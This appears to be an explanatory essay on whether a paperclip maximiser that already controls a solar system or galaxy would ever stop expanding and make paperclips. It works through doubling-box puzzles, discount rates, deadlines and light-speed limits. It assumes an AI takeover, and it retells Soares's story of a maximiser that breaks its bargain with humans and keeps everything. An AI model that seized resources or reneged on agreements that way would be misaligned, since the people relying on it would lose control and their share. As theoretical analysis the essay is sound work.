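# Would a maximiser that takes over a solar system or galaxy ever stop expanding and produce its target?

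## What is the question, and what does it assume?

The paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. According to Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in 2003 to illustrate how a capable artificial intelligence with a harmless-sounding goal could endanger humanity, because making paperclips takes metal and energy that people also use. The thought experiment usually ends with the takeover, but the question here is about what happens afterwards. Suppose the machine already controls a solar system or a galaxy. It can turn its resources into paperclips, or use them to gain control of more matter and energy, from which it could make more paperclips later. When, if ever, would it stop expanding and start making paperclips?

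In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Eugine_Nier explained why a maximiser might never produce its target. The comment appeared under Ben Kuhn's essay "A critique of effective altruism" (GreaterWrong, 2013), about a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good. Someone in the thread had argued that most of the movement's present charity matters only for the people it eventually draws into work on threats to human survival. Eugine_Nier replied that such logic has an "infinity discontinuity" problem. A paperclip maximiser has to choose between making paperclips and developing better ways of gathering resources. Better gathering leads to more paperclips in the long run, so it chooses that. The same reasoning applies every time it chooses, so it keeps getting better at gathering resources and never makes a paperclip.

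A saver can fall into the same trap. Take someone with £1,000 in an account that pays 5% a year, who enjoys money only by spending it. After one year the account holds £1,050, and after thirty about £4,300. Each year, waiting one more year looks better than spending, and a saver who always waits dies having bought nothing. The economist Joshua Gans, in *AI and the paperclip problem*, calls the ideas behind the paperclip worry "profoundly economic", and the description fits this part of it well.

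A maximiser is an agent that always takes the action it expects to yield the most of one thing, called its target. It can use resources to gain control of more resources (expansion) or to make the target (production). The growth rate is the fraction by which the resources it controls increase each year, like the saver's 5%. The switching time is when it stops putting resources into expansion and starts production.

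People who save do eventually spend, partly because they are impatient and partly because they expect to die. For a maximiser, the equivalent of impatience is a discount rate, the fraction of its value to the maximiser that a unit of the target loses for each year of delay. At 3%, a paperclip next year is worth about 0.97 of a paperclip now. The equivalent of mortality is a hazard rate, the chance per year of losing control, given that control has lasted until then. If a maximiser has neither, and growth never slows, there may be no best date to stop expanding. Either one can give it a best date to stop, depending on how that rate compares with the growth rate.

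### Why almost any target leads to expansion

Paperclips are the stock example, but the argument applies to any target that takes resources. GreaterWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* replaces them with microscopic paperclip-shaped squiggles, to make it clearer that humans would find the target nearly worthless. Physical objects take matter and energy to make, and so do the computers needed to answer a hard question. According to Wikipedia, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that a machine built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Besides matter and energy, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, lists efficient technology for colonising galaxies and whatever science that technology requires. This pattern, in which agents with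 very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, is usually called instrumental convergence.

### Three meanings of "as many paperclips as possible"

The phrase is ambiguous, and its meaning affects when the maximiser should make paperclips. It could refer to the number of paperclips ever made. A paperclip that lasts one second then counts as much as one that lasts a billion years, so the maximiser loses nothing by waiting unless waiting puts production at risk. It could refer to the number that exist at the last moment the maximiser cares about. Early production is then wasteful, if anything, because the paperclips have to survive until that moment and their metal could have been used for machinery in the meantime. Or it could refer to the number of paperclips multiplied by the years each one lasts, in which case each year of delay shortens the existence of every unmade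 paperclip by a year.

Yudkowsky first describes the maximiser's goal as the greatest number of paperclips existing, then gives a more detailed version. The maximiser's utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. "Linear" means that the billionth paperclip adds as much to the score as the first.

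Scoring by paperclip-years gives the maximiser little reason to start production early when the future is long. If paperclips made now could last another billion years, a year's delay reduces the value of each by a billionth. The maximiser still gains by waiting as long as its resources grow by more than about a billionth per year, which almost any expansion would exceed. It has a strong reason to start only when growth has nearly stopped or little time remains.

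A commenter posting as Gerardus Mercator put the definition to work against a relative of Eugine_Nier's claim. The opponent held that a rational maximiser would spend everything on protecting itself, since comets, aliens and dangers nobody has thought of never run out, and would therefore never get round to paperclips. Mercator wrote the value of a strategy $S$ as

$$u(S)=\int_0^\infty E[\text{paperclips existing at time } t \mid S]\,dt,$$

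which is the total paperclip-time the strategy can expect to produce. Protecting itself for ever scores zero. Making one paperclip as quickly as possible, and protecting itself for ever after that, scores $p \times x$, where $p$ is the chance that the paperclip gets made and $x$ is the time it can expect to survive. Any positive number beats zero, so a maximiser with this target would not choose endless self-protection.

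The argument is sound, and it applies equally to endless expansion, but it shows only that never producing is the worst plan available. It leaves open when production on any serious scale should begin. A maximiser could avoid the worst plan by making one paperclip and then expanding for ever. The formula also can't rank plans that have any chance of making a paperclip that lasts for ever, because the integral is infinite for all of them. Yudkowsky's phrase "over the lifetime of the universe" avoids this problem only if that lifetime is finite.

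### What the puzzle takes for granted

The question assumes a single agent that can decide when to switch from expanding to producing its target. If there were instead many machines that could copy themselves, and none could hold the rest to the goal, those that put more into copying and less into paperclips would leave more copies and eventually outnumber the others. Such a population might also expand for ever without producing much, but this would result from selection rather than anyone's decision, so the question of when best to switch would not apply.

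The question also assumes that the agent starts with secure control of its solar system or galaxy. This sets aside how the agent gained control, which is what most of the argument about AI takeover is about. The agent could still lose control later, and the hazard rate measures the chance of that.

The standard argument for goal stability is that a maximiser able to rewrite itself would keep its target, because a future self that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. Gerardus Mercator accepts this but allows that a freak accident, such as a coincidence of cosmic rays, could alter the goal against the agent's wishes. Expanding across a galaxy takes so long that this possibility should be counted among the other ways of losing control.

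Finally, the goal has no upper limit. This assumption does the most to generate the puzzle, and it is also the easiest to reject.

### Does the goal have to be unlimited?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine whose target is exactly one million paperclips would still have reason to expand after making them. It could never be quite sure it had made them, because its memories might be false or its sensors faulty, so building more equipment and counting again would always raise its expected score a little. If he is right, a limited target doesn't prevent endless expansion, but the machine would make the paperclips first and then expand to check them, instead of expanding first.

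One way round this is to put the ceiling on the expected number of paperclips instead of the actual number. A machine whose score stops rising once it expects nine paperclips then neither gains nor loses by counting them again, so the design doesn't determine whether it stops.

A deadline works better, because a machine with the goal of making a million paperclips today has succeeded or failed by midnight, and nothing it builds tomorrow can change the result. The wording of the time limit matters, though. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and observes that hoarding resources would only delay the milk. That is true until the milk is delivered, but afterwards an agent with Bostrom's doubts could still spend the rest of time confirming that it had arrived. A goal of delivering the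 milk within ten minutes would rule that out.

Repeating goals are a harder case. Suppose a machine's goal is to make ten million paperclips every year. It could make its count slightly more reliable by seizing all the resources on Earth. But that might cause a geological disaster or provoke successful human resistance, and either seems more likely than a miscount that has survived thousands of recounts. Either would also ruin next year's output, so the machine has a reason to leave the planet alone.

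This reasoning fits a machine that still shares a world with people who could stop it. It is much weaker once the machine controls a solar system, because resistance is then a small worry and the machine has a very long series of future quotas to meet. Expanding to stockpile matter and energy for those quotas is a sensible precaution. The yearly quota does remove the reason to postpone production, since this year's ten million paperclips are due this year. A machine with this kind of goal might well spread, but it would make paperclips the whole time, so Eugine_Nier's puzzle would not arise.

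Gallow objects more generally to instrumental convergence itself, distinguishing what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because the time it would take and the likelihood of failure outweigh the benefit of the money. Showing that resources would be useful to almost any agent therefore doesn't show that almost any agent will pursue them.

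Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. A function represents the desires by giving every possible world a number, higher for worlds the agent likes better, and Gallow draws that function at random. Gallow then asks whether the agent, facing $n$ options, is more likely than 1 in $n$ to pick an option of a certain kind. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other, so the answer depends on how probable those desires are. Gallow finds a bias towards options that leave less to chance, options that preserve the agent's present desires and options that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources.

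The answer depends a lot on which goals one counts. Gallow draws from all possible desires, nearly all of which assign numbers to worlds with no rule that anyone could state. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, instead takes all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple language and keeps those that could serve as workable utility functions. A program that short can express "more of this" but can't specify a separate value for every possible world, so we would expect goals like the paperclip maximiser's to be far more common in that population. We can't tell from either way of counting which goals an AI that people actually build and train would have, and Gallow makes a similar point about the limits of armchair reasoning.

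The objection is weaker for the switching question, which takes the maximiser's goal as given. An agent that wants ever more of something made of matter has a use for more matter, regardless of what a randomly chosen agent would want. Gallow's result is relevant to how likely such a maximiser is to exist. The billionaire example still applies, though. Expansion takes time, uses materials and may make the maximiser less safe, so the maximiser has reason to expand only while it expects the extra paperclips to outweigh these drawbacks.

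Writers on AI takeover often skip this calculation and assume that an expansion phase is followed by a production phase. Nate Soares does so in an essay against the hope that an AI's decision theory might lead it to spare humanity a few stars. In one of the essay's stories, a person releases a paperclip maximiser on the understanding that humans will get half the universe. When the machine has finished its "resource acquisition / expansion phase" and is turning to paperclips, it considers whether betraying the bargain now would have changed the person's decision then. It concludes that the person was only guessing, and keeps everything. Soares calls the story overly detailed, and his argument about bargaining doesn't depend on the two phases. But the story doesn't explain why a machine that gains by growing would ever finish expanding.

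## Why might a maximiser never start producing?

Eugine_Nier's comment states the puzzle briefly and without numbers. *The Doubling Box*, a post by the LessWrong user Mestroyer, gives a numerical version that is easier to examine. An immortal agent has a sealed box containing one token, and the number of tokens doubles every day. Each token can be exchanged for one utilon, an imaginary unit of whatever the agent values. When the agent opens the box, it keeps the tokens but the doubling stops for good, and it has no other way to get utilons. Leaving the box shut corresponds to a maximiser's expansion, and opening it corresponds to production.

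The agent gets 1 utilon if it opens the box immediately, 1,024 if it waits ten days, and $2^n$ if it waits $n$ days. Waiting one more day always doubles the amount, so no opening day is best. Never opening the box is worse than opening it on any day, because the agent then gets nothing. The agent therefore has no best plan. One commenter gives a simpler version without the box: you name a whole number and receive that many utilons. You could always name a larger number, but you get nothing if you never finish naming one.

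If no plan yields the most, the agent won't necessarily wait for ever, because the definition of a maximiser doesn't determine what it does in that case. Its behaviour depends on how it works out the value of waiting. If each morning it compares opening the box now with the best it could get by opening it on some later day, waiting always wins and it never opens the box. But it makes the same mistake every morning, because it values waiting for the sake of tokens that it will never collect.

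An agent could instead value waiting by predicting what it will do. Mestroyer recommends a similar approach, in which the agent treats its future self as a physical object that its present choices affect, and doesn't assume that this future self will choose well. This avoids the mistake but doesn't give the agent a best day to open the box. If the agent predicts that it will never open the box, waiting is worth nothing, so it opens the box today and the prediction is false. If it predicts that it will open the box tomorrow, it waits, and tomorrow the same reasoning makes it wait again. What a real machine would do in this position depends on details of its design that the word "maximiser" doesn't specify.

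*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a different problem with a similar name. It involves a theorem about chains of mathematical theories in which each theory proves that the next is sound, and the theorem matters for agents that rely on proofs about their successors. Such an agent can prove that somebody will eventually press a button, so it leaves the pressing to its successor. The successor does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. Each agent delays because it trusts the next one in an endless chain, even though waiting earns no extra reward.

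### The same problem in economics

Economists faced this puzzle decades earlier, when they asked how much a country should save. In his 1928 answer, Frank Ramsey gave the wellbeing of future people the same weight as that of people alive now. He considered discounting future wellbeing "ethically indefensible", as HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* recounts. Without discounting, however, total wellbeing over an endless future can be infinite under many different plans, so the totals can't be used to rank them. Ramsey instead measured how far each year's wellbeing falls short of "bliss", the highest attainable level, and chose the plan with the smallest total shortfall.

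In a 1965 paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Tjalling Koopmans described two ways Ramsey's society could reach bliss. Either consumers have all the goods they can use, or the economy has so much capital that more would add nothing to output. A paperclip maximiser always has a use for another paperclip, so it could reach bliss only in the second way, by running out of things to take over.

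Koopmans found that endless saving depends on how the planner counts people. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains the result for an economy whose population grows at a steady rate. A planner who adds up the average person's wellbeing across all dates, without discounting later ones, has a best plan. Zero is the smallest discount rate for which Koopmans found one. If the planner instead weights each date by the number of people alive, there is no best plan. At any date, the population could run down its capital and consume far more than usual. The later this splurge comes, the more people there are to enjoy it, so postponing it always raises the total. The splurge never happens, and in the limit society saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

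The first planner avoids endless delay because each person's share of the capital has a ceiling, and once the economy is near it, waiting longer doesn't make the splurge more valuable. A maximiser whose resources keep growing is in the second planner's position. Shiell proposes solving that planner's problem by excluding any plan in which consumption ever falls. Consumption always falls after a splurge, so nobody would have a reason to save for one. The rule is reasonable for a society that cares how each generation fares, but a maximiser would have no reason to adopt it, because its score depends only on the total.

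Asheim and Buchholz find that a planner who refuses to discount the future can still favour a wide range of plans. In three standard classes of economy, any efficient plan in which nobody is worse off than their predecessors can be the unique best one, given a suitable utility function. Which plan is best therefore depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Extra paperclips never lose value for a maximiser that values the billionth as much as the first.

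The same problem arises in charitable giving, where it is called the philanthropist's paradox. Suppose a donor's fund doubles every fifty years and the cost of doing good stays the same. The fund could do sixteen times as much good in two centuries as it could now, so the donor invests it. Later trustees face the same choice, and if they reason the same way, the money never reaches anyone. At some point, though, the fund could pay for every useful project, and growing it further would do no more good. A paperclip maximiser never reaches that point, because more resources would always let it make more paperclips.

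Rendall (2018) denies in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge* that people who refuse to discount could get trapped in endless saving, whether each generation followed the policy or merely tried to. Rendall gives one reason in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*. A moral rule has to apply to every generation in a similar position, so a rule that required ours to invest nearly everything would require the same of all later ones. Everyone would then be poor for ever, which no plausible theory could require.

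A maximiser that compares whole policies will reject "always reinvest" in much the same way, although it isn't following a moral rule. Like Gerardus Mercator's argument, this doesn't identify a best policy. Rendall also doubts that material investment pays off over very long periods, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks and Romans had invested more. This doubt applies less to a maximiser, because a captured star stays useful for a very long time.

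### Proposed ways out

Capping how much the agent can value anything doesn't solve the problem by itself. In Mestroyer's example the cap is 10 utilons, and the box is worth 5 on the first day, 7.5 on the second and 8.75 on the third. Waiting another day is always better, because the box's value keeps rising without ever reaching 10. But the gain from waiting shrinks every day, so even a tiny daily loss would eventually outweigh it. If the agent lost 0.01 utilons for each day it waited, it would open the box on the ninth day, when waiting one more day would add slightly less than 0.01. The same loss wouldn't make it open the original box, where the gain from another day keeps doubling.

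One commenter combined a ceiling with discounting, so that a reward is worth at most 1,000 utilons today, 500 tomorrow, 250 the day after and so on. This works for the original box, because day five becomes the best day to open it. Opening it then gives 31.25 utilons, compared with 16 on day four and less than 16 on day six.

Mestroyer responded by changing the box. Suppose first that the agent discounts future rewards but its utility has no ceiling. Let $D(t)$ be the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it is $t$ days away. If $D(t)$ never falls to zero, a box that holds $2^t/D(t)$ tokens on day $t$ is worth $2^t$ after discounting, so the agent again always gains by waiting. If $D(t)$ reaches zero at some moment, the box can add one discounted utilon a second before that moment, another half a second before, another a quarter of a second before, and so on. If there is also a ceiling,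 the box can move closer to it at ever shorter intervals and then vanish. These last two boxes defeat only an agent that can think and act as fast as it likes.

So no discount function works against every possible pattern of growth. But each of these boxes is tailored to the agent it defeats. A real maximiser's growth depends on physics and engineering, which nobody has tailored to its discount rate, so an ordinary discount rate above its growth rate could still be enough to make it start producing.

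Another proposal is to commit to a date in advance. Peter Vallentyne considers a similar idea in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001). At each moment, an agent can either produce some value, which ends all later production, or postpone and have a larger amount on offer next time. Requiring only a good enough result doesn't solve the problem if each choice is judged separately. If a hundred units are good enough, the agent may produce once a hundred are on offer, but it may also postpone, since even more will be on offer next time. It could therefore postpone for ever without making an impermissible choice. Vallentyne's remedy is to judge whole strategies instead of single acts, which permits "produce at time 100" but rules out "always postpone".

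For a maximiser, a commitment of this kind avoids the worst outcome but leaves the date arbitrary. Its goal gives it no reason to settle for a hundred units, and any date it considers is worse than the next. The commitment must also be irreversible, because another doubling will still be available when the date arrives. A commenter suggests selling the box to someone more patient, who would pay more for it than the tokens inside are worth today. This might work for an investor, but a maximiser that already controls everything around it has nobody to sell to.

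The agent could also leave the date to chance, by tossing a coin every day and opening the box when it lands heads. More generally, let $p$ be the chance that it opens the box on any day when the box is still shut. The chance that the box stays shut for $n$ days and then opens is $p(1-p)^n$, and it holds $2^n$ tokens by then, so the expected value is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} p(1-p)^n\,2^n \;=\; p\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\bigl[2(1-p)\bigr]^n.$$

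Each term is $2(1-p)$ times the one before. If $p$ is more than one half, the terms shrink and the sum is $p/(2p-1)$, which is 3 utilons when $p$ is 0.6. If $p$ is exactly one half, every term is one half, and if $p$ is smaller but not zero, the terms grow. So any nonzero daily chance of one half or less gives an infinite expected value, even though the agent will eventually open the box with probability 1. For resources that grow by 10% a year, the expected value is infinite for any nonzero yearly chance up to one in eleven.

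A maximiser can therefore have an infinite expected score and still end up producing. But opening the box at random doesn't give it a best plan. With a fair coin, the agent has a seven in eight chance of getting four utilons or fewer. A 1% daily chance of opening looks far better, but its expected value is also infinite. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test for such cases, which compares the plans' running totals of value over time to see whether one eventually stays ahead. By that test, a smaller daily chance $p$ always beats a larger one, and there is no smallest $p$ above zero. The agent would also have to be unable to ignore the coin. When it lands heads, the box holds a finite number of tokens, whereas ignoring the result and tossing again tomorrow has an infinite expected value.

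Mestroyer's own answer is that any real mind has a finite number of states. If it repeats a state, it will loop forever and never open the box. It should therefore wait as long as it can without repeating a state, and then open the box. Mestroyer compares this to a "busy beaver", the program of a given size that runs for longest before it stops. Each finite mind then has a best day to open the box, but that day varies from mind to mind.

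This would hardly constrain a maximiser. Only 300 bits of memory are enough to count about $2\times10^{90}$ days, and expansion adds memory, which pushes the date back further. Physical limits on growth would take effect much sooner.

### Can the rewards keep growing?

One commenter on *The Doubling Box* imagined that each utilon was a paperclip. After a year the box would have to supply about $9\times10^{109}$ paperclips, but the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. A real maximiser would be bound by physical limits like this one, even though a thought experiment can assume different physics.

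Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, argue that the value any decision can affect is finite, unless current physics is fundamentally wrong. If the world economy grew 2% a year, its output would be $10^{860}$ times larger after 100,000 years, a period in which nothing sent from Earth could get much beyond the Milky Way. To estimate how much the galaxy could be worth, they imagine converting all of it into plutonium-239, at about $5 a milligram. It would then be worth $3\times10^{32}$ times as much as everything humanity could now invest, but over 100,000 years that is a return of only 0.075% a year. Turning the galaxy's whole mass into people who each produce as much as the entire world does today would still return only about 0.1% a year.

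The underlying reason is that an agent can't expand faster than light. It can control at most a sphere whose radius grows at the speed of light, so the matter inside grows with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth. Over much longer periods, the expansion of the universe limits the agent to a finite amount of matter.

A maximiser has a best plan if its matter and time are finite, because a finite amount of matter can take only a finite number of arrangements in a finite time. Sandberg and Manheim give limits on both the matter and the time. A finite list of possible outcomes always has a best one, or several tied for best. The best plan might involve an extremely long wait, but it can't be to produce nothing if some other plan would yield a paperclip. Slower growth alone wouldn't guarantee a best plan, since a box whose contents grew with the cube of its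 age would still hold more tomorrow. An upper limit on value wouldn't guarantee one either, because the box whose value approached 10 utilons had no best day to open it.

Sandberg and Manheim accept that there is a very small chance that the true laws of physics differ from those we know and allow infinite value. In an expected value calculation, even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite one. They reply that the usual case for following expected value relies partly on facing many similar gambles, so that good and bad luck even out, whereas the question of which physical laws are true arises only once. A person could reasonably ignore such a small chance. But a maximiser, as defined here, always follows expected value. If it gave any probability to a loophole in physics, it might keep expanding and looking for one instead of making paperclips.

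### A fixed deadline

The puzzle has a definite answer when the maximiser knows that everything will end at a time $T$. Suppose it wants to make as many paperclips as possible by then. Reinvested resources grow continuously at rate $r$, while each unit of resources put into production makes $a$ paperclips per year without being used up.

In a short interval $dt$ at time $t$, one unit of resources can either make $a\,dt$ paperclips or build $r\,dt$ units of new resources. Those new resources could then make $a\,r\,(T-t)\,dt$ paperclips by the deadline $T$, so building is better when $r(T-t)$ is greater than 1, which means when more than $1/r$ years remain. Well before that point, the advantage of building is even larger, because the new resources can also be used to build more. The best plan therefore puts everything into expansion until $T-1/r$ and everything into production after that.

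The total gives the same answer. If the maximiser starts with resources $K_0$ and switches at time $s$, the number of paperclips it makes is

$$N(s)=a\,K_0\,e^{rs}\,(T-s).$$

Switching later gives the maximiser more resources but fewer years to use them. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r(T-s)=1$, so the best switching time is $s=T-1/r$.

With growth of 10% a year and a deadline 1,000 years away, the maximiser expands for 990 years and then makes paperclips for ten, with about $10^{43}$ times the resources it began with. If the deadline were only eight years away, it would start producing at once. If it counts paperclip-years instead of paperclips, the same method gives a production phase of $2/r$, or 20 years, so with the 1,000-year deadline production would start in year 980.

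Growth of 10% a year couldn't last that long, because a solar system multiplied by $10^{43}$ would contain far more atoms than the observable universe. Growth would have to slow well before year 990, so the maximiser would switch to production earlier.

In this model, the length of the production phase depends on the growth rate, not on the deadline. With a million years available, the maximiser would still produce only in the last ten. Postponing the deadline delays the start of production by the same amount, and with no deadline production never starts. Shiell finds a similar pattern in Koopmans's economy. For every finite horizon there is a best plan, which uses up the last of the capital exactly at the end, but as the horizon gets longer, the best plan approaches saving everything.

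To follow the rule, the maximiser has to know when the end will come. Rendall thinks this is the real difficulty for people who refuse to discount, because they can't work out from their principle how much to save unless they can foresee the end of the world. In the example, if the maximiser starts ten years too early, in year 980, it makes about 26% fewer paperclips. If it plans for year 1,000 and the end comes in year 990, it makes none. Rendall considers discounting a defensible response, as long as it comes with a rule against risking catastrophe. A maximiser that could put probabilities on the possible end dates could instead weigh the chance of losing everything in the coming year against the gain from another year of growth.

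## How would discounting fix the moment to stop?

A maximiser that values later paperclips less has a reason to start making them even if it expects to last for ever. One reply to Eugine_Nier's comment offered this discounting as the solution. Whether discounting gives the maximiser a time to switch from expanding to making paperclips depends on how its resources grow.

Let $R(t)$ be the resources the maximiser controls after $t$ years, and let $d$ be its discount rate. A paperclip made $t$ years from now is worth $e^{-dt}$ of a paperclip made today, which for small rates is almost the same as losing the fraction $d$ each year. Assume for now that the maximiser can't expand and produce at once, so it puts everything into expansion until time $T$ and everything into production after that. Twice the resources make twice the paperclips, so the value of switching at $T$ is proportional to

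$$V(T)=R(T)\,e^{-dT}.$$

This is true whether the maximiser melts everything down for paperclips at once or runs factories indefinitely. The derivative is

$$V'(T)=R(T)\,e^{-dT}\left[\frac{R'(T)}{R(T)}-d\right].$$

The fraction $R'/R$ is the growth rate. Another year of expansion gains more than the delay loses while this rate is above the discount rate $d$, and less once it is below. If growth slows steadily, the maximiser should therefore switch to producing its target when its growth rate has fallen to $d$.

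If growth never slows, the rule gives no date for stopping. With a constant growth rate $r$, the value of switching at $T$ is $R(0)\,e^{(r-d)T}$. A maximiser that grows at 10% a year and discounts at 3% gains about 7% by waiting another year, however long it has already waited, so it always has a reason to wait, as in Eugine_Nier's puzzle. If it discounts at 12%, it should start producing immediately.

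Someone else in the thread objected that discounting solves the problem no better than not discounting, because both depend on how fast resources grow. Discounting only changes how fast growth has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. This is correct for constant growth. But a maximiser spreading through space can't keep growing at a constant rate, and once its growth rate is heading towards zero, that rate will eventually fall below any discount rate above zero. Without discounting, a deadline or some risk of loss, the maximiser would have to wait until growth stopped completely.

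### Growth limited by the speed of light

For a sphere that expands at a fixed speed, $R$ is proportional to $t^3$ and the growth rate is $3/t$, which is 3% a year in year 100, 1% in year 300 and 0.1% in year 3,000. It equals the discount rate when

$$T=\frac{3}{d}.$$

In a flat disc, such as a spiral galaxy seen on a large scale, the maximiser's matter grows with the square of time. The growth rate is then $2/t$, which falls to the discount rate $d$ at $t = 2/d$, and the maximiser switches from expansion to production at that time.

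With a discount rate of 1% a year, the maximiser expands for 300 years. At the speed of light, its sphere would then be 600 light-years across, which fits inside the Milky Way's disc, roughly 1,000 light-years thick. With a discount rate of 0.01%, it expands for about 20,000 years, according to the formula for a disc. The formula for a sphere would give 30,000 years, but it is less accurate here because the maximiser would run out of stars above and below it long before then.

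The speed of expansion doesn't affect these dates. A maximiser that spreads at a tenth of the speed of light has a thousandth of the volume at every date, but its growth rate is still $3/t$, so it would also switch after 300 years.

Switching at the wrong time loses less of the possible value here than it did with a fixed deadline. A maximiser that discounts at 1% and expands through a sphere still gets 56% of the best possible value if it switches in year 150, and 40% if it switches in year 600.

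### Crossing empty space

Matter isn't spread evenly. A maximiser that has used everything in its solar system gains nothing while its probes fly to the next star. Its growth rate during the flight is zero, so a maximiser that looked only at its current growth rate would give up on the trip. It has to compare the totals before and after instead. Suppose it takes $s$ years to multiply its resources by $m$. After the wait, the resources are worth $m\,e^{-ds}$ times what they are worth now, which is an improvement only if

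$$d<\frac{\ln m}{s}.$$

Suppose that reaching the nearest star system takes ten years, at a little under half the speed of light, and doubles the maximiser's resources. The trip is worthwhile if the discount rate is below $\ln 2/10$, or about 7% a year. If travelling to the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, also doubled its resources, the trip would be worthwhile only at a discount rate below about 0.00003% a year. In both cases, the maximiser should go if the trip takes less time than discounting takes to halve a paperclip's value.

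The 7% threshold is too low if more stars lie beyond the first. Suppose the maximiser has two stars after ten years and eight after twenty. With a discount rate of 8%, stopping after ten years gives it 0.90 times the value of staying at home, but stopping after twenty gives it 1.6 times the value of staying at home. It should therefore set out even though the first star isn't worth the trip by itself. The gap rule has to use the best later stopping point, which may be several stars away.

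These gaps explain why a maximiser might stop at the edge of a solar system or a galaxy. A wide range of discount rates would keep it inside the Milky Way. If it starts near the centre and the stars are spread evenly, its growth rate as it reaches the rim is about 0.004% a year. With any discount rate between 0.00003% and that figure, it would fill the whole galaxy and then stop, because the gain from Andromeda wouldn't justify the delay in reaching it. The table assumes expansion at close to the speed of light.

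| Discount rate per year | Time for a paperclip to lose half its value | Where expansion stops |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 year | the home solar system |
| 1% | 69 years | about 300 light-years away |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | about 20,000 light-years away |
| 0.001% | 69,000 years | the edge of the galaxy |
| 0.00001% | 6.9 million years | somewhere beyond Andromeda |

Human impatience can have the same effect. In a *Space Policy* article, Gottlieb lists our tendency to steeply discount later generations as one of the obstacles to colonising space.

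### Would a discounting agent leave its planet at all?

PhilGoetz (2011) argued in the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future* that it has almost no reason to. The post models the Milky Way as a flat disc 100,000 light-years across, with 100 billion stars that thin out steadily from the centre to the edge. A civilisation starts at the centre and spreads at the speed of light. After $t$ years it holds about $120t^2-0.0016t^3$ stars, and each star yields the same value every year without running out. The model has no separate production phase, because every star starts yielding value as soon as the civilisation reaches it.

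PhilGoetz based the discount rate on investment returns, which double an investor's money roughly every ten years. Value therefore halves for every ten years of delay, a discount rate of about 6.9% a year. The $t^3$ term makes little difference over the first few centuries, so the total value is approximately

$$\int_0^\infty 120\,t^2e^{-at}\,dt=\frac{240}{a^3},\qquad a=\frac{\ln 2}{10}\approx0.0693.$$

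According to the post, everything after the first ten years makes up only 3.3% of this total. PhilGoetz concluded that an agent with these preferences needn't consider expanding beyond its planet, and would scarcely care that staying there would eventually lead to the extinction of all life. PhilGoetz therefore warned against turning the universe over to a rational expected-utility maximiser.

The percentage is reversed. The integral comes to about 720,667, of which the first ten years contribute about 24,008, or 3.3%. The other 97% comes later. The post gives 5,805 for the first ten years and 6,006 for the total, both without the factor of 120, which doesn't affect the percentage. But 5,805 is the value of everything after year ten. PhilGoetz evaluated the formula at year ten and forgot to subtract the result from its value at year zero.

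The commenter Dreaded_Anomaly gave the correct figures and checked them with several programs. PhilGoetz replied that they couldn't be right, since with a ten-year halving time half the value should come in the first ten years. That would be true if the number of stars were constant. In the model, though, the civilisation has four times as many stars in year 20 as in year 10, and each is worth half as much, so year 20 is worth twice as much as year 10. PhilGoetz suspected a software error and declined to investigate further.

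Even with this correction, exponential discounting eventually outweighs any growth that follows a fixed power of time, but at this discount rate it takes about a century, not ten years. Half the value comes in the first 39 years and 99% in the first 121. Only about 0.01% comes after year 200, when the civilisation has covered 200 of the 50,000 light-years to the edge of the galaxy. An agent with this discount rate would therefore care very little about the galaxy beyond its own neighbourhood.

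The advice to stay on one planet is wrong, because a civilisation that had to choose between expanding and producing would do better to expand first. The rule for a disc gives 29 years of expansion. A sphere is a better model over such short distances and gives 43 years. It also reduces the first decade's share of the value from 3.3% to 0.6%.

Another commenter, CuSithBell, asked whether an agent with the same preferences that expanded anyway would end up with more value. PhilGoetz said no, because expanding means not doing something else. That is a fair point about expansion in general, but the calculation doesn't include this tradeoff. In the calculation, every extra star only adds value, so it can't show that staying at home is better.

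The original conclusion holds up better for an agent that thinks fast. PhilGoetz also considered minds that run 100 times faster than ours and discount by the time they experience. For them, value halves every tenth of a calendar year, and all but a fraction of about $2\times10^{-27}$ of the total comes in the first ten years. This figure is correct. The rule for a disc would have such an agent switch after about three and a half months, when even light would have covered less than a tenth of the distance to the nearest star. Running about four times faster than our minds is enough to put half the value in the first ten years.

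Carl Shulman pointed out that an agent that discounts by experienced time could get round this by going into storage while probes or other agents carried on colonising. It would experience no time while stored. A maximiser could likewise switch off its thinking during long flights, and the flights would then barely reduce the discounted value of its target. The effect of discounting therefore depends heavily on whether the rate applies to calendar years or to the agent's own experience.

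### Where would the discount rate come from?

Most of the criticism in the comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future* targeted its exponential discounting. Manfred argued that we do care what happens fifty years from now, so if exponential discounting implies that we don't, it is a poor description of what we want. The commenter gjm complained that the post equated rationality with exponential discounting and never listed "don't discount exponentially" among the ways to avoid its conclusion.

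PhilGoetz replied that other forms of discounting are inconsistent, so anyone who wanted an AI to use one would be deliberately building an irrational machine. PhilGoetz also argued that feeling concerned about the far future is not good evidence of real concern, since few people act as if they care about it.

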